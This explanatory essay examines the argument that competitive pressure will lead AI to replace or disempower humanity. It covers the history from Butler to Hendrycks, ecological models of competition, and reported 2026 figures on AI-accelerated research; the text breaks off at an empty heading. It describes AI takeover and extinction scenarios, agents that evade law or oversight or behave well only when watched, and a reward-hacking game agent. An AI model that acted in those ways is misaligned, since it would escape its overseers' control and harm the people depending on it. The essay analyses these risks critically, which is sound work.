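# Will competition from AI replace humanity? The argument, its forecasts of mass death, and how they hold up

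## What is the claim that competition will replace humans with machines?

According to the replacement claim, competitive pressure will cause artificial beings to take the place of humans, whether or not anyone wants it. Writers have made this claim since the 1860s, when machines ran on steam, and several people who worked on computers and robots revived it in the twentieth century. Unlike the more familiar story of a rogue machine that turns on its makers, it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake or intend harm. Firms buy the machines that do the job best, armies field the weapons that win, and many such choices gradually displace humans. The predicted outcomes range from unemployment to human extinction. In the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's version, a war kills billions along the way.

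### The argument in steps

The authors who make the claim do not number their premises, and they do not all rely on every one of them, but the argument they share runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can come to match humans at whatever firms and states compete over: making goods, doing research, persuading people, fighting.
2. Machines improve faster than humans do.
3. Firms and states that use the machines beat those that do not.
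4. No firm or state can stop alone, because whoever stops loses to those who carry on.
5. So humans lose their place.

Premise 1 used to be about engines and looms, but it is now mostly about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a web browser or a code environment. A calculator speeds up an accountant's work, but an agent that could keep the books, chase the invoices and file the returns would leave the accountant with little to do. The premise only requires machines to produce results that a competitor would pay for, whether or not they think or feel as people do.

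If machines come to match people, premise 2 implies that they will then outcompete them. People take about twenty years to raise and train, while engineers can redesign a machine in months and copy the better design at once. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) pointed out that signals travel through the brain at hundreds of metres per second but through electronics at nearly the speed of light, about a million times faster. Human genes also fix the brain's architecture, whereas an "artilect", his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, could rebuild its own. But faster hardware does not establish how soon a machine could run a company. Machines that start far below human ability can also improve quickly and then level off before reaching it, so premise 2 supports the argument only if premise 1 is also true.

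A machine can be better at a job and still not replace the human who does it, if the law requires a human judge or patients insist on a human nurse. Premise 3 therefore assumes that such preferences and rules are weak, or that competitors without them will overrun the places that have them.

Premise 4 makes the outcome seem inevitable. De Garis expected military powers to argue that they could not risk stopping work on artilects, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". But the premise is too weak to support the conclusion by itself. Even if nobody can stop alone, everybody might stop together, so the argument must also assume that no agreement to stop will be reached, or that none will hold. De Garis did supply this assumption, since he thought it unlikely that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist within the 20 to 50 years he allowed. But he also thought the prospect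 of artilects was a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government in that time, which somewhat weakens the assumption.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls that the United States gave up developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He says it did so because hostile states and terrorists could easily copy such weapons once they were developed, so building them would have made the country less safe. That reasoning applies poorly to a machine that earns its owner money every day, and Joy himself stresses that robotics has commercial uses which germ warfare never had. The case shows that premise 4 does not always hold, but it is less reassuring about the technologies at issue here.

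### Three things that "losing their place" can mean

The conclusion in step 5 is vague, and writers slide between three readings of it.

Displacement means that humans lose jobs, income or their share of resources to machines, but live on. For people to lose their jobs, the premises above must hold and machines must also undercut people at nearly every task, including any new ones, so that displaced workers can't find other work. The loss of income requires a further premise, because people without jobs can still live well if they own the machines or if a government taxes the owners and shares the proceeds.

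Disempowerment means that humans live on, perhaps idle and comfortable, but can no longer steer the institutions that govern their lives. It requires that people hand over decisions as well as work, and that they cannot take the decisions back. The best-known description of how that might happen comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy, who knew one of the wounded, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and felt compelled to answer it. In Kaczynski's scenario, people lose control gradually, without surrendering it or having it seized. They let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions turn out better, until the system is too complex for any human to run and switching it off "would amount to suicide".

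Extinction, meaning that no humans are left, requires more than the other versions of the claim. The machines must be able to mine, build, make repairs and copy themselves without human help, since otherwise they would not outlast us. They must also take up land, energy or materials that people cannot live without, with nobody setting aside enough for people to survive on. In a passage of *Robot* (1999) that Joy reprints, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this would happen in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for "matter, energy, and space, incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and humans, unable to buy the necessities of life, would die out. But he went straight on to say that we do not live in such a market. Governments collect taxes, and taxes on robot labour could keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. So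 even the most quoted statement of the extinction version depends on how long governments run by humans could keep taxing robot labour to support people. In Moravec's account, disempowerment therefore seems to come before extinction.

Kaczynski described another way humanity could go extinct, in which a small elite that controls the machines decides that the rest of humanity is a burden and kills it off or lowers its birth rate. The result might look similar, but it would come from a human decision, and premises 1 to 4 do not imply that anyone would make that decision.

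### Where natural selection comes in

Much of this literature borrows Darwin's vocabulary, often loosely. Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits. It requires all three conditions, and dandelions in a lawn that is mowed every week meet them. Some plants flower high and some flower low (variation), and the seeds of low-flowering plants tend to grow into low-flowering plants (heredity). The mower cuts the tall heads before they set seed but passes over the short ones, so the short plants leave more offspring because of their height (a difference in reproduction). After some years most of the dandelions are short, even though the gardener wanted no dandelions at all.

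The example shows why the idea appeals to people who think nobody will control the outcome. AI systems might come to meet the same conditions, since versions differ, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions run in far more copies than others. Since 2023, several researchers have based the argument on this possibility.

The five-step argument, however, does not need natural selection. A firm could replace its staff with identical machines that never change, and the staff would still lose their jobs. Selection matters for the additional claim that the machines that multiply will be those with selfish traits, which help them persist or spread at others' expense ("selfish" implies no feeling or intention). Whether that follows depends heavily on who does the selecting. Cattle, for example, have become tamer over thousands of years of breeding by farmers.

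### Forecast, warning and endorsement

Someone who makes this argument may be offering a forecast (this will happen), a warning (this will happen unless people act) or an endorsement (this should happen). The forecast is wrong if machines don't replace humans, but the warning can still be right if people prevented the disaster by heeding it. An endorsement needs a judgment about what is worth having, so findings about who wins a competition can't establish it. Joy borrows an example from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who imagined tiny self-copying devices that crowd out all life on Earth. Drexler remarked that the devices might be superior in an evolutionary sense to everything they replaced, but that this would not make them valuable.

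Few of the claim's main authors keep to one of the three, and some of the confusion about what they meant comes from this.

### From Butler to Joy

Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He suggested that selection by people, based on usefulness, does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, but faster. He expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, rather than go extinct. Man would probably be better off, because machines would still need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. That dependence would last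 until machines developed reproductive organs, which he found hard to imagine.

In the last paragraph, Butler moves from forecasting the machines' rise to urging that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". If readers thought this impossible, he added, that only proved that their servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how serious he was. He also regretted that steam engines show so little sign of courtship, and the letter reads as a joke about an idea he could not quite dismiss.

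Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, according to his preface to *Erewhon*. In the novel itself, published in 1872, it became a treatise that persuades a country to destroy its machinery. The treatise's fictional author fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He compares the perhaps twenty million years that conscious beings have had with how far machines have come in the last thousand. This is premise 2. The treatise also contains what may be the earliest statement of premise 3. Its author argues that machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so they have got man to do it for them, and he warns that anyone who neglects to advance them "is left behind in the race of competition". A rival philosopher in the novel replies that machines are only detachable human limbs, a spade being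 a longer forearm, an objection that people still raise.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave a reason why the improvement might speed up. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It would end people's need to work and lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how to build such a machine. Once people had built one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could, at many times the expense, build one with that of a human baby, and then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed the date would be 1978.

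Good belongs in this history with a reservation, because he hoped to avoid competition. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, since rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two would probably decide to merge. He also saw a problem with his own proposal, which was that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), the article that made him famous and that most writers date to 1965, opens by endorsing the project: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

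The claim took its modern form in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). Butler's machines needed human help to reproduce, but Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to manage their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement sooner or later. "When this happens, the new genetic takeover will be complete," he wrote, meaning that human culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next and no longer need human bodies. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's review of the book, described the result as a division of life more basic than that between plants and animals, between an organic empire and an inorganic one. Moravec endorsed this outcome as well as forecasting it, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. In a passage reproduced by another reviewer, Rasmus, he promised that what awaits is "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future.

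Moravec readily admitted that his dates had changed. In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) recalled that his early magazine article had said it would take billions of dollars of hardware to build what might be one humanlike machine. Updates to the article predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years, and *Mind Children* "rescheduled" it for ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. The later forecast was for a much cheaper machine, so these are not quite repeated misses of the same target.

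Kevin Warwick, a British researcher in cybernetics, made the same forecast but did not welcome it. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that economic incentives drive automation and that arms races push armies to give robotic weapons ever more autonomy. He also argued from selection that machines need not start out wanting to take over, because among machines that modify themselves, those that drift towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist being switched off. "All the signs are that we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot," he concluded. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, gave much the same answer as Butler's rival philosopher, that people use computers and not the other way round. That was plainly true of the computers of 1997. It does not answer Warwick's argument about self-modifying machines, but it does leave him to show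 how ordinary computers would turn into them.

Moravec's *Robot* then added the price mechanism described above and a comparison to South American marsupials that lost out to northern mammals. This book and Kurzweil's alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy accepted most of the forecast but was not calm about it. He expected computers by about 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, and thought this enough to make an intelligent robot possible. But after a career of trying to make software reliable, he doubted that people could design a successor species and have it turn out as they hoped.

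Joy added to the argument by grouping robots with engineered organisms and nanoscale machines, because all three can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, "one bot can become many". He also turned the argument into a warning and proposed a remedy he called relinquishment, in which humanity would agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge and would verify that nobody did. He recognized the obstacle to this, writing that the pace was being forced this time not by an enemy but by "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know".

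In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true. The comparison, like Good's date of 1978, is a fair caution against predicting the future from a technology's potential. Neither example refutes the argument, because a premise about what machines can do may be false for decades and then become true.

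Premises 1 and 2, on what machines can do and how fast they improve, are empirical, and so is the question of whether states can agree to stop. The claim that a better competitor must drive out a worse one is theoretical, drawn from evolutionary biology, ecology and economics, and the extinction version of the argument depends on it most heavily. The argument's steps include no moral premise. People add one when they warn against replacement, assuming that the loss of humanity would be bad, or when they endorse it, denying that the loss would be bad.

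## Do faster-changing competitors drive out slower ones?

There is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, and it got stronger in late 2026. Writers who predict that machines will replace people often conclude from this speed that machines will drive humans out, but that step is much weaker. In the standard ecological model of competition, the losing side's survival depends on how many rivals there is room for and how much each rival takes of what the losing side needs, not on how fast either side multiplies. Fast redesign could change both quantities, though, and in that form the speed argument still has force.

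### Why machines can change faster

Machine generations are short, if a generation is the time between one version and its successor. According to release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and five successors to it by the end of May 2026, or one every ten or eleven weeks. At that rate, about 130 versions would come out in one human generation of 27 years. Not every version is much of an advance. Opus 4.1 scored little more than a point higher than Opus 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Short generations have also never been enough by themselves to drive out slower-changing competitors, and elephants still live alongside bacteria that divide every half hour or so.

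Developers also choose what to vary. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. A developer who sees that a model is bad at arithmetic can work on arithmetic, borrow a technique from a rival, or scrap the design and start again. Evolution can't start again, because every intermediate organism has to survive and reproduce. Developers can't fully predict what will work, and many of their experiments fail, but they waste far fewer tries than a blind search would.

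AI systems now do some of this work themselves. In the CORE-Bench test, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

AI abilities can also be copied. Each new surgeon has to spend years learning what other surgeons already know, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers. Whoever has the file can run as many copies as their computers allow, and every copy has the original's abilities. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Abilities spread between developers too, though less perfectly. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone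 can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

AI changes far faster than human genes, but human groups compete mainly through skills, firms and laws, which can change within years or decades. People have hardly changed genetically since 1700, yet they have learned to vaccinate, fly and build computers, and have passed these skills on by teaching, writing and selling. Such changes are still slower than a new AI model every ten weeks. People can also adopt the machines' improvements, though this helps them only as long as they still have something to add.

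### How fast is AI changing now?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that no model since had led for as long, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

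The lead can change often because progress is fast or because several companies are evenly matched. Some of the changes are also too small to be certain. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.6 and 155.9, and Epoch's uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide. The slope of the index is a better measure of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

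In all of these cases, one AI model overtook another. This turnover supports premise 2, but it happened among AI models, and the customers who switch between them are people and firms run by people.

AI may also be speeding up its own improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that the company measured. The 26% also depends on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude examine how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign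 the ratings.

Even if AI leads a quarter of the work, the whole project may not go much faster. If research tasks had to be done one after another, and AI did 26% of them instantly while the rest took as long as before, the project would still take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, so the true gain could be larger. But the example shows how the September figure could be consistent with Anthropic's finding, in its August risk report, that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Rodriguez recounts that finding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor).

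That finding was soon superseded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

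Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The day before it told investors, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was unsure. It made its determination "based on what we expect from future models", according to the filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

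The doubling is the best available estimate for one company, but few people are in a position to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The case also rests on models that the public cannot use. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no change in the trend, although he thinks the internal models rule that out. METR gave very little weight to the most striking figure, which came from a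 poll in which staff guessed that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive.

Unlike a bacterium, an AI company can also decide to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on getting the model to behave as intended. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and notes that Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This matters for the replacement claim because people still set the length of a machine generation, though under the pressure that premise 4 describes.

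### What a small advantage does over many generations

The arithmetic behind the speed argument comes from population genetics. Take a population with two types, in which the better type leaves 10% more successors per generation. If p is the better type's share now, its share one generation later is

p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p)

The denominator adds up the successors of both types, so that the shares still sum to one. It is easier to follow the odds, p / (1 − p), because they simply grow by a factor of 1.1 every generation. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations n is therefore

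n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96

This change would take 48 years among machines with generations of six months, and about 2,600 years among humans with generations of 27 years. At the ten-week pace of the Claude Opus releases, it would take machines about 20 years.

The size of the advantage matters as much as the length of a generation. If the better type leaves only 1% more successors, the same change takes about 920 generations, or about 460 years if each generation lasts six months. With a 50% advantage, it takes 23 generations, or a little over 11 years.

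Each calculation in the comparison follows a single population, in which a better type of machine spreads among machines or a better type of human spreads among humans. Neither models a race between machines and people. The comparison also assumes that the machines meet the conditions for natural selection. In one respect it understates their speed, because a developer who finds a better version can replace every old copy at once instead of waiting 96 generations for it to spread.

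The formula describes a contest between humans and machines only if it is applied to something both hold. Let p be the share of the world's resources that machines control, and suppose their holdings grow by 10% more than human holdings in every period. After 96 periods, the machines' share rises from 1% to 99%, leaving humans with 1%, which sounds like the end of humanity when stated this way.

### A share is not an amount

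Whether a falling share of resources would end humanity depends on what happens to the total. Suppose that the world starts with 100 units of resources and humans hold 99 of them. The total then grows to 100,000 units, while the human share falls to 1%. Humans now hold 1,000 units, about ten times as much as before. They have probably lost most of their power, but their smaller share would not by itself cause anyone to starve.

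But a growing total protects humans only if it grows very fast or their share of it falls slowly. For humans to keep the 99 units they began with, the total must grow 99-fold. Over 48 years, this takes growth of about 10% a year, far more than the world economy has ever sustained. At 3% a year, the total only quadruples, and humans end up with about 4 units.

Some resources can grow only a little or not at all. The Earth's land area is fixed, and so is the sunlight that falls on it. If machines come to hold 99% of the farmland, people have lost that farmland, even if software has become abundant. Cheaper goods elsewhere also don't reduce the amount of land and sunlight a person needs to stay alive. An argument that humans will go extinct therefore has to be about resources that are both scarce and necessary to humans. Ecologists have a model of competition for such resources.

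### When one competitor drives out another

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that one competitor drives out another when both depend too heavily on the same limiting resource. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s with single-celled organisms called *Paramecium*. When he grew two species in the same tube on the same food, one died out. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

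The usual mathematical description is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. For humans and machines they are

dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − (H + aM) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + bH) / K_M)

H is the number of humans, M is the number of machines, and t is time, so dH/dt and dM/dt are the rates at which H and M change. r_H and r_M are the growth rates that humans and machines would have with unlimited room. K_H and K_M are the carrying capacities, the largest number of each that the environment could support if the other were absent. Each machine takes up a fraction a of the room that one human needs, and each human takes up a fraction b of the room that one machine needs.

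The expression in the large brackets is the part of the capacity that is still free. The population grows when this is positive and shrinks when it is negative, which happens when the two sides together need more than the total capacity.

Suppose the environment can support 100 humans or 1,000 machines. Each human takes the place of one machine, so b = 1, and each machine takes 0.05 of a human's place, so twenty machines use up what one person needs. Even 1,000 machines would then take only 50 of the 100 human places. The populations stop changing at about 53 humans and 947 machines. (More than 50 humans remain because they also keep some machines out.) The human population falls by almost half, which would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but humans persist.

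If each machine takes up 0.2 of a human place, so that five machines use what one person needs, then 1,000 machines take up 200 places. Only 100 exist, so the human population shrinks until nobody is left.

In this example, humans survive if a × K_M is less than K_H, which means that a full population of machines leaves some human places free. With capacities of 100 for humans and 1,000 for machines, humans survive if a is below 0.1.

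Neither growth rate appears in that condition. r_H and r_M each multiply the whole right-hand side of their equation, so they don't affect where the populations stop changing. Machines that multiply a thousand times faster would fill their share of the world sooner, but at a cost of 0.05 they would still leave 53 humans. In the fatal case, the growth rates affect the timing. Once the machines have reached 1,000 and few humans remain, the human population falls at about the rate r_H. If that rate is 2% a year, the population halves roughly every 35 years, and machines that multiply faster could not speed up this last stage.

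So in this model, a faster-growing competitor does not always drive out a slower one. The model does not show that humans are safe, though, because nobody has measured a or b for humans and machines, and the numbers above are only illustrations.

### What redesign could change

A defender of the speed argument can fairly reply that the model holds a and K_M fixed, while fast redesign changes exactly these numbers. A new version of a machine might run on less energy, so that the same power stations support more machines and K_M rises. Another might be able to work farmland or cool itself with fresh water, neither of which earlier machines used, and then a rises. Animals can evolve in these ways too, but slowly enough that ecologists can often treat the numbers as constant for the length of a study. That would be a bad assumption if a new machine appeared every few months.

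The effect can be abrupt. In the table, humans have a capacity of 100 and each human still takes the place of one machine.

| Machine capacity | Human places each machine takes | Humans in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 53 |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 26 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 143 |

Doubling machine capacity from 1,000 to 2,000 is enough to make humans go extinct rather than survive, although no single machine takes more from them than before. This argument is more serious than the one from growth rates, and it requires neither hostility nor natural selection.

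The outcome is better for humans in the last two rows. If redesign makes machines ten times as numerous but cuts what each takes from humans to a tenth, about as many humans survive as at the start. Machines that run on desert sunlight, or outside the Earth altogether, might fit that description. If a is negative, each machine increases the number of humans who can be supported, for instance by growing food or purifying water, and the human population ends up above its old capacity. Most machines today are of this sort, because people build them to be useful.

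Redesign thus makes larger changes possible, but it doesn't determine whether they help or harm humans. A defender of the replacement claim has to explain why successive versions would take more of what humans need, and why nobody would stop them. The equations describe organisms in a tube and don't account for laws. People can reserve land, ration electricity or refuse a building permit, and each of these lowers a or caps K_M. Whether people would keep the power to do so depends on politics and markets, so the biology can't settle it.

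### The marsupials of South America

Moravec supported his forecast with an example from natural history. In the passage of *Robot* that Joy reprints, he wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. He said that after the Isthmus of Panama joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. He credited the northerners with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and means of reproduction. Even if he had the history right, the example would show that better competitors win, not that faster-changing ones do.

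He was repeating a long-standing account. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) reports that earlier researchers blamed competition with northern carnivores for the loss of South America's native predators, which would make it a classic example of competitive exclusion. The paper argues against this explanation. The explanation is appealing because northern mammals did very well in the Great American Biotic Interchange, when mammals from the two continents mixed. More than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North American genera have southern ancestors, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents. The study lists several possible reasons for the imbalance, including the land area and habitats available on each side.

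The predators were the sparassodonts, close relatives of the marsupials. They ranged from the size of a rat to around 200 kilograms. The last of the large ones weighed about 120 kilograms and had sabre teeth. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) uses the fossil record to estimate how often sparassodont species arose and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, and the group never recovered. The last sparassodonts lived about 3 million years ago.

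These dates fit badly with Moravec's story. Carnivores from the north reached South America between 9 and 3 million years ago, so the sparassodonts had been in decline for at least 8 million years before the first arrived. The isthmus closed around 3 million years ago, according to *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, and the main waves of migration started about 2.7 million years ago, when the known sparassodonts were already gone. The decline took some 14 million years rather than a few thousand.

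Although the decline began before the immigrants arrived, they could still have finished off the sparassodonts. Tarquini and colleagues tested whether the sparassodonts' rates rose and fell with the number of species of other predators, and found no significant link with northern carnivores or any other rivals. Sparassodonts died out faster when there were fewer kinds of prey, such as the hoofed animals called litopterns. The rates also tracked temperature, carbon dioxide and the rise of the Andes. These correlations can't prove a cause, but the study didn't find the one that competition would predict.

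Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues studied the pair that looks most like a textbook case, the southern sabre-tooth *Thylacosmilus* and its northern counterpart *Smilodon*, by comparing the climates in which people have found fossils of each. *Thylacosmilus* overlapped little with one species of *Smilodon*. It overlapped considerably with another, but that species has left no fossils in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* is known to have lived. The test is weak because the main comparison used only 12 fossil records of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of *Smilodon*, and because a species that a rival had already pushed out of an area would also show no overlap with it. The result counts for more because it agrees with earlier work, including a 2013 paper by Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz that they cite among the studies with no clear evidence of competition.

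The fossils also have a geographical gap, because most South American sites lie far from the equator, while the immigrants came in through the tropics. In *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues (2015) found that tropical and temperate South America already had distinct sets of mammals before the main interchange. A contest in the tropics might therefore have left little trace in the south. Competition may have played some part, but the marsupials can't be used as evidence that superior competitors quickly eliminate inferior ones. Opossums, which are marsupials, still live all over South America.

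The sparassodonts offer one piece of evidence about speed itself. Small mammals have shorter generations than large ones and tend to evolve faster at the molecular level. Tarquini and colleagues found that small-bodied sparassodont lineages produced new species more often, but that these species disappeared sooner than those of large, slow-breeding lineages. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because palaeontologists give a new name to a species that has changed enough and count the old one as extinct, even though its descendants live on. With that caveat, faster change did not help a species in this group last longer.

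## Would natural selection turn AI systems against humans?

Redesigning machines harms humans only if successive versions take more of what humans need, and natural selection could be one reason they would. It tends to spread traits that help their bearers multiply, including traits that hurt others, most reliably where nobody decides which individuals reproduce. People still decide that for almost all AI systems, so the dispute is mostly about how effective that control is when people compete with one another and can't see everything their systems do.

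### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known version of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that humans could lose control of their future as a result.

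To support the first premise, he argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection. He points out that even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs and training data, so the new model resembles older ones. He compares AI agents with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as more websites stopped working properly in it, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

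Firms and militaries do most of the selecting in his account, though nobody in his examples wants selfish AI. He imagines companies that give their agents a goal and a limit, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, plus a few profitable things, so it does better on average and rivals copy it. Companies also drop human checks after months without a correction, because checking costs money. In the military example, commanders might estimate a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a certainty of losing the war if only the enemy does. They could rationally accept the 10% risk, even if losing control might kill everyone.

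The second premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. Hendrycks expects similar results among AI agents. An agent that a business relies on so heavily that switching it off would be expensive is more likely to still be running next year than one that operators can easily switch off.

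Animals also cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would protect humans. Animals help partners who will repay them, but AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from repayment. Animals also help relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, which doesn't affect his point.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so kinship would give AI systems little reason to help us. Finally, cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better still without humans in it.

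He uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI system counts as selfish if it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed, or if it helps engineers build a better successor that they understand less well. Some of this has probably happened already. But AI agents with, as he puts it, "no motivation to cooperate with humans" would be a much larger change, and the examples of displaced workers don't show that such agents will emerge.

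### If humans do the selecting

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose the friendly ones, as they did with dogs. Hendrycks replies in an appendix that people often reward something other than what they meant to. In one boat-racing game, developers rewarded an AI agent for hitting targets, and it learned to circle through the same three forever, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. An agent that behaves well only when someone is watching would be even harder to breed out. Careful developers might still produce friendly agents, but less careful ones would then build more selfish agents that outcompete them. Once an economy depends on an agent, it may be too late to select against it.

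His last answer is that the distinction is unhelpful. He argues that people mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

This makes the first premise easy to accept but weakens the case for the second. If a manager's choice of software counts as natural selection, then natural selection is certainly shaping AI. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred. Evidence about selection by people comes from cattle, wheat and dogs, and it looks quite different. Hendrycks can reply that competition leaves AI developers less freedom than a dog breeder has. That may be true, but it is a claim about markets and arms races, which biology can't establish.

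He thinks selection by humans still has some use, and his remedies rely on it. Developers could train agents to weigh several moral theories in a simulated parliament, so that no single theory dominates. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use automated tools to inspect agents' inner workings. Many AI systems could also work together, with human help, to stop any one that tries to seize power. He calls this an AI Leviathan, and admits that it would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest or if the members colluded against people. None of these remedies is enough alone, so he recommends combining them. But competition would weaken a conscience that puts an agent at a disadvantage, just as it weakens a limit on lawbreaking that does the same. Global coordination to reduce the competition itself fits his diagnosis best, but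 he mentions it only briefly.

### What a model would have to show

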